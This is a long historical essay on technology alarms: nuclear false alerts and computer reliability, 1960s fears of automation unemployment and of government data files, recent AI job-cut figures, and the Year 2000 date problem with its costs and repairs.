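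Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite warning system showed an American missile launch, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that the warning was false. He told The Washington Post in 1999 that he had reasoned nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he had not trusted the new system, but that he had been far from certain. He had to decide before ground radars could help him, because they could not detect the missiles until roughly halfway through their flight. The radars never detected any. Investigators concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

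Most of what the public knows about that night comes from the recollections of Petrov and other retired officers. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him might also have waited for radar confirmation, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war. Still, he had much less information than his American counterparts, who could check the false displays against working sensors within a minute or so.

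### The computer scientists' warning

Some computer experts were among the people most worried about computers. In 1981 researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, began the discussions that led to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed relying on computers for decisions about nuclear war. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with the group, made the fullest case against this in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning 1987). He agreed with most reviewers that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980, but he worried about what the same errors might do in a crisis.

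In a crisis, officers would be less likely to assume that a warning was a computer error. Each side might also notice the other's precautions and respond with its own, so that one false alert set off a chain of real ones. Borning cited a night during the Suez crisis of 1956, when American commanders heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet on the move. One American general feared that together the reports might set off NATO's plan for a massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a planned exercise.

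Borning also argued that engineers could not test for this, because people learn to trust a complicated system by using it in real conditions, and nobody wanted to practise with both sides on high alert. A mathematical proof that a program met its specification would not help if the specification had left something out. In October 1960 the warning system indicated a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising Moon, which its designers had not thought of.

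Borning could not find out whether the Soviet system had suffered similar failures. Petrov's false alarm had happened more than three years before Borning wrote, but the Soviet Union had kept it secret. The public record therefore made the danger look smaller than it was, at least on the Soviet side.

He mainly criticized launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles when sensors detect an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos, so supporters of the policy argued that a country that waited might lose its land-based force. They also argued that an enemy would have less reason to attack if it expected to hit only empty silos. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a limited version, for use if American submarines ever became vulnerable, in which the United States would fire about 50 unarmed missiles and arm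 them in flight by coded command.

Borning objected that Garwin's plan relied on satellites alone, giving up the second kind of sensor. The Soviet Union would also see 50 missiles coming without knowing that they were unarmed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, instead wanted the United States to wait 24 hours after an attack before retaliating, though the command system might not survive that long.

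Neither government announced launch on warning as its policy, but American generals said they had to keep it as an option, and Blair testified that the forces were "operationally geared" for it. *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a White House memorandum from Odom to Brzezinski in June 1980, compared the American war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. Odom wanted forces that could survive an attack and let the president respond "at a time of our choosing".

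David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent years on programs for military aircraft, attacked a different plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan had proposed in 1983 as a shield against nuclear missiles. In June 1985 Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its computers and gave his reasons in eight short essays, reprinted as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

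In most engineering, Parnas argued, a small change in the input causes a small change in the result, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. Software is different, because a tiny change can send a program down another path, and large programs have too many paths to test. Programmers make military software reliable by repairing it in use. Parnas mentioned the debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Nobody could ever be confident that a missile shield would work, because its first realistic test would be the war itself, with no time for repairs, against weapons and decoys that the enemy could change beforehand.

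John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied in *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985) that no law of computer science prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, and engineers have since proved much larger programs correct than anyone could in 1985. But proofs don't answer Parnas's point about the enemy, because they can't show that the designers correctly guessed what it would do. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, so the prediction was never tested.

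### What governments fixed

The false alerts soon led to repairs. NORAD got the separate test facility it had been refused, changed the filler message so it no longer resembled an attack, and added a display of what it was sending out. A permanent telephone link joined the command posts. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now told him to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first in most conditions. In June 1980, the Joint Chiefs barred commanders from raising the readiness of forces on a computer's warning unless the sensors confirmed it, according to a Pacific Command history that the National Security Archive released.

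Replacing the computers took much longer. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's auditor, found the computers inadequate and expected NORAD to keep them until the late 1980s. In 1985 GAO testified that false events had not stopped and that modern equipment would not be ready before 1992. The deeper problem of time also remains, since the United States still keeps land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes.

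Soviet planners responded to the same pressure by relying more on automation. They feared that an American strike would kill their leaders first, so in the 1980s they built a system called Perimeter. If the system detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles.

### Good checks or good luck?

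American officials found these events reassuring. In 1979 Brown praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Bartholomew (1980) wrote in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a State Department memorandum from that month, that the computer performed only a "burglar alarm function" and played no direct part in decisions to retaliate.

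Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that they had organised the system badly. He thought that if the false alerts had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have been more nervous and sent up the bombers, or done worse.

The officials' account of 1979 and 1980 is more convincing. People caught the errors because designers had deliberately given them a second source of information. Luck probably helped too, since the errors of June 1980 produced absurd numbers and none of the American alerts came at the height of a confrontation. In 1983 tension was greater and the second source of information arrived late, so more depended on which officer happened to be on duty.

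A handful of successes also can't establish that the checks were very reliable. Suppose that each of the four main alerts, in November 1979, twice in June 1980 and in September 1983, had carried a one-in-twenty chance of war. The chance of getting through all four would still have been

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81,$$

or about four in five. The real risk may have been far lower, but this record fits either figure.

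The fear of accidental nuclear war therefore had more basis than the panics that came to nothing. Computers did report attacks that weren't happening, as critics had said they would. No such war has happened so far, and people worked to prevent one, both during the false alarms and by making repairs afterwards. Nobody can say whether there would have been a war without that work.

### Keeping people in control

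Governments have since made promises about AI that rest on the same faith in human judgment. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable promise by then. These promises are political, and no inspectors check whether governments keep them.

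The American commitment also covers the information that reaches the president, while the statement with China mentions only the decision. This difference matters because people were in charge throughout June 1980 and still started the bombers' engines twice in response to random 2s. They recognized the false alarms because they could check the sensors themselves. If an AI system combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, the officers might have nothing independent to compare it with. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues for keeping AI out of nuclear command systems altogether, because engineers cannot give adequate assurance of how it will behave, but says the Pentagon is unlikely to give up new technology.

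## Did the 1960s fears of mass unemployment and total surveillance come true?

The armed forces already used computers to detect missiles, and by the early 1960s factories, banks and government offices were buying mainframes too. This led to warnings that machines would do so much of the work that most people could no longer earn a living, and that the government would gather everything it knew about each citizen into a single electronic file. These fears were about livelihoods and liberty rather than survival, and policymakers in Washington took them up much faster than they did the warnings about thinking machines.

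### Wiener writes to the car workers

On 13 August 1949 Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. A large industrial company had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic controls. The letter, available online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), describes what he would have told the company to build. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and turn the shafts that drove the machinery. Other instruments would measure the shafts' position and feed it back so the computer could correct itself. Wiener was sure this would lead to "the factory without employees".

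Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years. If a war forced the country to replace drafted workers quickly, he thought large-scale unemployment might follow within two years. He had refused to advise the company, but he knew somebody else would have the same idea, so he offered to support Reuther's union whether it helped to make the machines and kept the profits for workers or tried to suppress the machines. He was worried about wages as well as jobs, because anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept a slave's conditions, "whether the slaves are human or mechanical".

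War broke out in Korea ten months later, but it did not cause a rush to automate on the scale Wiener had imagined, and unemployment was only about 3% when the war ended. His longer forecast was more accurate for some workers than for the country as a whole. According to the essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, more than a million factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to the first wave of automation, but unemployment across the economy did not rise on anything like that scale. In 1969, at the end of Wiener's twenty years, the American rate was about 3.5%.

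### A memorandum on the end of jobs

Unemployment rose gradually after the Korean War, and by the early 1960s it was staying above 5%. In a memorandum published in March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) attributed this to "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee's members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. Cybernation was one of the memorandum's three revolutions, along with those in weapons and civil rights.

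The committee's argument was more about income than technology. Most people can buy things only because they have a job. When a machine replaces them, they live on small welfare payments and buy less, so other firms sell less and lay off workers too, even though the machines could produce enough for everybody. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and that the industrial system was "no longer viable".

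As evidence, the committee cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year since 1960, faster than the historical average. The official count of 4 million unemployed left out people who had given up looking for work, and the committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs. The unemployment rate among Black teenagers was about 30%.

The committee wanted the government to plan and encourage cybernation, and to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked. For the transition, it proposed public works, building up to a million cheap homes a year, and training 100,000 more teachers annually. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, dissented from these transitional proposals because they expected machines to take most of the new jobs as well.

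Two of the memorandum's claims were specific enough to check within a few years. It said that demand could not grow fast enough to employ everybody, and that Black unemployment would not fall substantially. But the official unemployment rate for non-white workers fell from 10.8% in 1963 to 6.4% in 1969. The rate was still about twice that of white workers, as it had been when the committee wrote.

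### The commission's diagnosis

Congress had the same worry and in August 1964 created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to investigate. Its members included Reuther; Robert Solow, an economist who studied growth; and Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that the country was about to have more productivity than its institutions could handle. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 2% a year before 1947 and by 3.2% a year since. The increase was not revolutionary, and some of it came from farming.

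The commission explained unemployment with simple accounting. If workers produce 3% more per hour, an economy that sells no more than before needs about 3% fewer hours of work. If more people are also looking for jobs, it has to sell more still. Unemployment therefore falls only when

$$\text{growth in output} > \text{growth in the labour force} + \text{growth in productivity} - \text{fall in hours per worker},$$

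with each term in per cent a year. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth would have prevented the rise. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965, although the machines kept improving. The commission summed this up in the phrase "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

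Both groups accepted that machines were displacing people, but they disagreed about whether the government could raise spending fast enough to create other jobs. The memorandum said recent experience had shown this to be impossible. The commission pointed to the 1964 tax cut, which seemed to be doing it. The Vietnam War makes it harder to judge who was right, because it raised government spending and took young men out of the labour market. West Germany and Japan show more clearly that fast mechanisation didn't have to cause mass unemployment. Productivity was growing faster there than in the United States, and unemployment was around 1% for most of the 1960s.

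The commission still took job losses seriously. Coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in the seven years to 1954, and farm machinery had pushed many Black workers off the land just as cities were losing the unskilled factory jobs they might have taken. The commission proposed that the government act as employer of last resort, guarantee families a minimum income and offer fourteen years of free schooling. These proposals were close to the Triple Revolution programme, although the two diagnoses differed sharply. Reuther and four other members still complained that the report lacked urgency.

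Congress adopted only parts of the programme. President Nixon's plan for a minimum family income passed the House of Representatives in 1970 but failed in the Senate. In 1971 Congress began paying for public service jobs. A 1973 law continued the scheme, which employed about 700,000 people at its peak in 1978 before President Reagan ended it. In 1975 Congress also created a tax credit for low-paid workers. The credit still exists, but it goes only to people with earnings, so it strengthened the link between jobs and incomes that the memorandum had proposed cutting.

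The sharpest criticism of the commission appeared in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. The reviewer imagined a commission of horses meeting in 1907. It would have found that the number of working horses had always risen, and that they ate better and worked shorter hours every year, and it would have expected these trends to continue. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over the horses' work. The reviewer argued that no amount of government spending would have saved the horses' jobs, because machines could do everything they did. The reviewer thought people would escape this fate by voting for a different division of income, and complained that the commission had barely discussed who would own the machines.

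### Why jobs survived, and who lost

Horses could offer only one kind of labor. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues that most human jobs combine many tasks, and that a machine that does some of them cheaply makes the others more valuable. His best-known example is the cash machine. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Each urban bank branch needed over a third fewer tellers than before, but branches became cheaper to run and, helped by deregulation, banks opened over 40% more of them. The number of tellers therefore rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. This growth was later reversed as customers moved to a newer technology, banking by phone, and the number of tellers had dropped below 400,000 by the early 2020s.

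Economies also adjust on a larger scale. Autor notes that farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, yet the share of adults with jobs rose over the century. People spent their higher incomes on things their grandparents did without, which created jobs producing them. Few Americans choose to work only the 17 or so weeks a year that would earn them the average income of 1915.

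Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, trace the worry to the eighteenth century and find that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were mostly wrong. Economists of the time could foresee which jobs machines would end but not which jobs new products would create. People have kept making this mistake. Mokyr and colleagues quote a union leader, cited approvingly in a 1995 book, who predicted that within thirty years 2% of the world's workforce might be enough to meet all demand. That period ended in 2025, and billions of people still work.

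However, people do work less. In the rich Western economies, the average worker put in about 2,950 hours in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. Someone who predicted in 1870 that machines would eliminate half of each person's work would have been right. This didn't cause a catastrophe, because the reduction came as shorter days and longer holidays, mostly shared among people who kept their jobs.

The losses were shared much less evenly. Factories quickly put Britain's handloom weavers out of business after 1815. Mokyr and colleagues write that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with the productivity gains of the Industrial Revolution. Weavers who expected to die poorer because of the machines may well have been right, even though their grandchildren did better.

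*Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* (Dizikes, 2020) reports that something similar has happened to less educated workers in the United States. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose research it describes, compared the jobs that automation removed from an industry with those that new kinds of task added.

| Period | Jobs displaced, average for industries adopting automation | Jobs added by new tasks |
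|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | 17% | 19% |
| 1987–2016 | 16% | 10% |

Automation removed jobs at about the same rate in both periods, but after 1987 new work no longer made up for the losses, and it went mainly to the better educated. Low-skilled workers' real wages have fallen since the 1970s. The memorandum's picture of a class of workers shut out of a prosperous economy therefore describes the decades after 1987 better than the 1960s. Dizikes reports that Acemoglu doesn't think this was inevitable and partly blames what he and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", such as supermarket self-checkouts. These replace workers without making anything much cheaper, so they create little demand for labour elsewhere.

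### What 2026 has added

AI has revived the argument because it extends to the reasoning and office work that displaced workers used to move into. Employers now openly attribute job cuts to it. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports the bank's count for May 2023 to October 2026. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 such cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 alone. Its monthly figures varied widely, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, which suggests that they reflect what employers choose to announce as much as what AI can do. Even the eleven-month total is small compared with the well over a million people whom employers nationwide lay off in an ordinary month. In November, national unemployment was 4%, about the same as when the commission reported in 1966, though payrolls shrank by 6,000.

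These counts leave out people who were never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing recruitment rather than raising unemployment. If so, young people would suffer first, and an OECD survey described in *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (People Matters, 2026) offers some support for that. Among employers who had cut staff because of AI, nearly half said younger workers were hit harder, and 9% said older workers were. But employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. Growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, so the survey can't show that AI created those jobs.

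Studies of the whole labour market have found little effect from AI so far. An analysis by the Yale Budget Lab in October found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations before and after 2023, using records of how people use the AI system Claude. They too found no effect on employment, but they estimated that real wage growth had declined by 6.7% in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was largest among service workers, and they found none among top earners. AI may not have caused this decline, because low-paid workers had won unusually large raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and a return to normal wage growth would look much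 the same in the data.

The 1964 warning of an economy without jobs was a false alarm on any reasonable timescale. Acting on the warning didn't prevent mass unemployment, since the tax cut came before the memorandum and the income guarantee was never adopted. The narrower warning, that particular groups would lose their livelihoods, came true for miners, car workers and others. Autor concedes that the past can't settle whether AI will replace most workers as tractors replaced horses, because no economic law guarantees every adult a living.

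### A data centre for statisticians

The automation commission also wanted a national computer system to match people with jobs. The reviewer of its report in The New York Review of Books particularly welcomed its call to modernise federal statistics. By then, a more ambitious plan to do so was in serious trouble.

In 1965 a committee of the Social Science Research Council, led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, urged the government to create a federal data centre. Agencies stored their data in incompatible forms and sometimes threw the tapes away. An economist who wanted to know whether job training raised people's earnings needed one agency's list of trainees and another's wage records, and could seldom get both. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, and a task force led by the economist Carl Kaysen both reviewed the plan favourably.

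The planners intended the centre for statistics only. Dunn distinguished a statistical system, which uses individual records to calculate totals and averages, from an intelligence system, which reports on individuals. The difference lies in how people use the files. The centre would have to keep names or Social Security numbers to match a trainee's record to the same person's wage record. Anyone who controlled the centre could then look up a person as easily as calculate an average.

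Cornelius Gallagher, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, held three days of hearings on the plan in July 1966. The writer Vance Packard warned about the power it would give the people who ran the computers. Others feared that a youthful arrest or a bad school report would follow people for life, because the computer would keep the record permanently. The law professor Arthur Miller later predicted that computers might become the center of a surveillance system that exposed people's homes, finances and friendships.

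Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer whose ideas later helped shape the internet, gave the most far-sighted testimony. He warned the subcommittee that if agencies and companies each computerised their own files and then connected the computers, they would end up with much the same dossier without a central building and without anybody having decided to create it.

In August 1968 Gallagher's parent committee recommended that no work on the centre go ahead until its planners could guarantee privacy, and the government never built it.

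### From the hearings to the Privacy Act

The first careful study of what organisations were doing with computers was reassuring. For *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), Alan Westin and Michael Baker visited 55 organisations and found that most had simply moved their paper files onto tape and were not yet collecting much more information about people than before.

But the government was already spying on its critics by older methods. In 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed that about a thousand plainclothes soldiers were watching civilian protesters and that the Army stored some of what they gathered on computers. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina held hearings in 1971. A far larger programme stayed secret until 1975. For thirty years, telegraph companies had been giving the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of international telegrams,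 and by the end analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month. As with the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the danger was greater than the public record showed at the time.

Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked a committee chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware for rules. *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, which the department published in July 1973, proposed five:

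1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct a record about themselves.
5. An organisation that keeps personal records must make sure they are reliable enough for their purpose and guard against misuse.

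Ware's committee also opposed making the Social Security number a universal identifier, because a single number makes files easy to join. It wanted Congress to apply the rules to every automated system of personal data, in both government and business, with penalties for breaking them.

President Gerald Ford signed the Privacy Act on the last day of 1974, less than five months after the Watergate scandal forced Nixon to resign. The act put most of the five rules into law for federal agencies. Agencies must publish a notice of each system of records, let people see and correct their files, and get written consent before disclosing them. People can sue agencies that don't comply.

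The Act does not cover private companies, except contractors that run a system of records for an agency. Ervin's original bill would have covered them and created a federal privacy board. Banks, insurers and retailers objected to the cost, and Ford opposed a new regulator. Senators also had much less evidence of abuse by business, because the scandals at the time were about the government. A 1970 law already gave people some rights over their credit reports. Congress compromised by setting up a temporary commission to study the private sector. In 1977 the commission made more than 160 recommendations, but Congress acted on few of them. Fifty years after the Act, the United States still had no general federal privacy law for business, though about twenty states had passed their own.

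### How the files grew anyway

Agencies can also get around the Act's main restriction, because it lets them disclose a record without consent for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which they collected it, and they largely decide for themselves what is compatible. In 1977 the government began comparing welfare rolls with its own payroll to find employees drawing benefits they were not entitled to. It needed only two tapes and a program to do this, not a data centre. In 1988 Congress required agencies to sign written agreements for such matching and to let people contest the results, but it did not forbid the practice.

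Businesses had even more freedom. Credit cards, loyalty schemes, websites and then smartphones recorded what people bought, read and searched for, and where they went. Firms called data brokers combined the records and sold them. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission examined nine brokers and found that one had 3,000 categories of data for nearly every American consumer, a much fuller file than the one Gallagher's witnesses had feared.

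The government could obtain much of this material in turn. The Supreme Court ruled in the 1970s that people have no constitutional protection for records they hand over to a bank or telephone company. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, showing who rang whom, when and for how long. Congress ended that bulk programme in 2015. In 2018 the Court said that police generally need a warrant to get a phone's past locations from the telephone company, but agencies have sometimes bought location data from brokers instead. An official report declassified in 2023 acknowledged that American intelligence agencies were buying large amounts of commercial data about people.

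### The privacy panic cycle

Sceptics think the usual story about privacy exaggerates the harm. In *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argued that fears about new devices follow a regular course. At first few people pay attention. Then campaigners raise an alarm, and journalists and politicians spread it until it is far out of proportion to the problem. The fears fade as people use the product, and eventually almost everyone moves on. Their examples start with the portable Kodak camera of 1888, which some beaches and monuments banned, and include later devices such as radio tags.

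These scholars argue that lawmakers who act at the peak of a panic may ban useful things to prevent harms that never come. The case of the National Data Center supports this argument better than most of its critics would admit. Researchers lost a tool that could have shown which social programmes worked, and Americans were tracked just as much without it.

But the cycle describes how much people express worry, which is poor evidence of whether they were right. Fear can fade because the danger was imaginary, because a law dealt with it, or because people have given up. Castro and McQuinn's first example fits the second explanation fairly well. Anger about snapshots and gossip in the press prompted Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to write "The Right to Privacy" in 1890, and in 1903 New York made it illegal to use a person's picture in advertising without permission. A 2015 survey by Joseph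 Turow and colleagues supports the third explanation. They found that 58% of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little.

There are good reasons to fear government files in particular. Census records were also collected purely for statistics, but during the Second World War the Census Bureau used them to help the Army locate Japanese Americans for internment, by supplying counts for small areas. In 2007, the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found that the bureau had also given the Secret Service names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in 1943, after Congress had suspended the confidentiality rules.

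But central files don't always lead to oppression. Denmark set up a national register in 1968, the year Congress stopped the American plan, and gave every resident a number that most public offices use. Swedes have had such numbers since 1947. Neither country became a police state, and both produce some of the world's best social statistics. Sweden also passed a law in 1973 that required organisations to get a licence from an inspectorate, which could refuse, to keep computer files on people. The United States rejected both a central file and a regulator.

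The surveillance warning came true in a different form. Companies and intelligence agencies did much of the collecting, through many connected systems, as Baran had foreseen. For an ordinary American, the usual consequence has been targeted advertising or a wrongly refused loan, not political control. Surveillance has not become total, but it has come closer each decade. Concern about surveillance also changed policy more than the alarm about jobs did. Ware's five rules helped to shape the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines and, through them, European law, which applies to companies as well as governments.

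In the United States, the old plan has partly come back. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, to find waste and fraud. Unions and other groups sued under the Privacy Act to keep his Department of Government Efficiency out of Social Security files. That June the Supreme Court let the department's staff see the records while the case continued.

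## Was the Year 2000 problem a false alarm or a disaster averted?

Most government and company computer files in the 1960s recorded the year with two digits, so computers could not tell 2000 from 1900. Almost nobody worried about this at the time, but by the late 1990s people feared that payrolls, banks, power stations and lifts would stop at midnight on 31 December 1999. Nearly all of them kept working, and people still disagree about why. Some think engineers repaired the fault, known as the Year 2000 problem or Y2K, just in time, while others think most of the danger never existed.

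### Two missing digits

Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, explains the fault by working out the age of someone born in 1950. A computer that leaves out the century gets the right answer in 1999 and nonsense a year later:

$$99 - 50 = 49, \qquad 00 - 50 = -50.$$

A system that encountered such a number might carry on as usual because the date made no difference to its work, accept the number and fill a database with errors, or stop altogether. It was almost impossible to predict which would happen in a particular system, so organisations had to check every system.

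Computers also put dates in the wrong order, since 00 comes before 99. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, repeats a story from the late 1980s about the British retailer Marks & Spencer, whose stock system supposedly treated tinned meat due to expire in 2000 as nearly 90 years old and rejected the delivery. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because she had been born in "88". Thomas led the Y2K work of the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche for several years, so he knew the problem well but had a reason to think the work worthwhile.

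Programmers had left out the century to save space. A punched card held only 80 characters, and computer memory was expensive. Engineers interviewed by Columbia Engineering recall that later machines had room for two more digits, but that many early databases were copies of the cards. A 1968 federal standard specified six digits for a date, two of them for the year, and a 1971 national standard let programmers shorten the year where the century was obvious. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself, that he had been proud of the space he saved, and that it had never occurred to him that anyone would still be using them.

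### Warnings, sober and otherwise

Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, published the first known warning in 1971, advising "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 he wrote that programs might fail in 2000. For years, few organisations did anything about the problem. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of computer managers were fully aware of it, but only 15% of senior managers were. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

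Congress held its first hearing on the problem on 16 April 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. Several witnesses called the fault an infrastructure issue, because computers helped run the water, gas, electricity, telephone and banking systems. The same worry led President Clinton to issue a directive in 1998 on protecting infrastructure from computer attacks.

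Over the next three years the forecasts varied widely. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, expected society to collapse, and some people who agreed with him hoped that a simpler one would replace it. Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist, worried about a global recession. He advised readers of *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) to "Prepare for the worst", and he came to put the chance of such a recession at 70%. Forrester, a research firm, predicted serious failures in the most important systems of 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT.

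Officials were less gloomy, and became more confident as repairs went on. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett of Utah, who led the Senate's inquiry, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession. By early 1999 his committee thought talk of the death of civilisation was greatly exaggerated but the problem was "very real", according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*. The committee expected the worst trouble abroad.

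*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999) gave the Commerce Department's forecast six weeks before the date. The forecast was for no more than a "transient effect" on American growth, with a spike in failures at the new year that might be smaller than people thought. This was close to what happened. The official forecasts for the United States were fairly good by late 1999, although North's predictions were badly wrong.

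Officials were worse at predicting problems in other countries. The United States and Australia planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some of them, and in November 1999 a British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Neither Italy nor Germany suffered serious disruption.

### Repairs and their cost

In February 1998 Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, led by John Koskinen, to coordinate the work of federal agencies and encourage everyone else. The Senate created its special committee that April. It held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies, partly to get chief executives to deal with the problem rather than leave it to their computer departments. By 1997 most audit firms had already told clients that they would need proof that essential systems would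 work before approving the clients' accounts.

Companies were reluctant to tell one another what they had found. A manufacturer that declared its product safe might be sued if it was wrong, and competitors who shared information risked breaking antitrust law. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited firms' liability for statements made in good faith and eased the antitrust problem. The Y2K Act of July 1999 was meant to discourage frivolous lawsuits and give firms time to repair faults before anyone sued.

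The surest repair was to expand every year to four digits, but this meant changing the data, the programs and any other system that exchanged dates with them. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for choosing the century. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It would then correctly calculate that someone born in "50" turned 50 in "00". But in 2020 a program with that rule would read the year as 1920, and Thomas says nobody knows how many such programs remain.

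Fixing the dates was usually simple. Most of the money went on finding them and testing the repairs, which could easily introduce new errors. Nobody kept a proper account of the total cost. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), collected figures from the White House budget office, the Commerce Department, a Newsweek journalist and two research firms, Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC). Koskinen had his own estimate of the worldwide cost.

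| Who estimated | What the estimate covers | US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| White House budget office | US federal government | 8.34 |
| Commerce Department | United States | about 100 |
| IDC | United States | 134 |
| Gartner | United States | 150–225 |
| Koskinen | World | about 200 |
| IDC | World | 320 |
| Newsweek journalist | World | 500 |

The federal figure is the most reliable, because agencies had to report what they spent. Koskinen based his figure on the assumption that the United States accounted for about half of the world's spending. Some of the money bought new equipment that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway, so even an accurate total would overstate the cost of the fault.

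Other governments joined late. When the United Nations first invited national coordinators to New York in December 1998, about 120 countries sent someone, and Koskinen thought half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries came the following June. The Pentagon invited Russian officers to Colorado to watch its missile-warning data over the new year, in case the fault set off another false alert like those of 1979 and 1980.

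### What broke

Engineers could turn a system's clock forward to see how it would behave. Thomas describes several cases in which they did this or found faults by other kinds of inspection.

| What people checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Chrysler set the clocks at a Michigan car plant to 31 December 1999 | The security system let nobody in or out, and the clocks that recorded working hours failed |
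| A Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000 | The computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down |
| Britain's defence ministry examined its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles | A fault in the field equipment would have made the system unusable |
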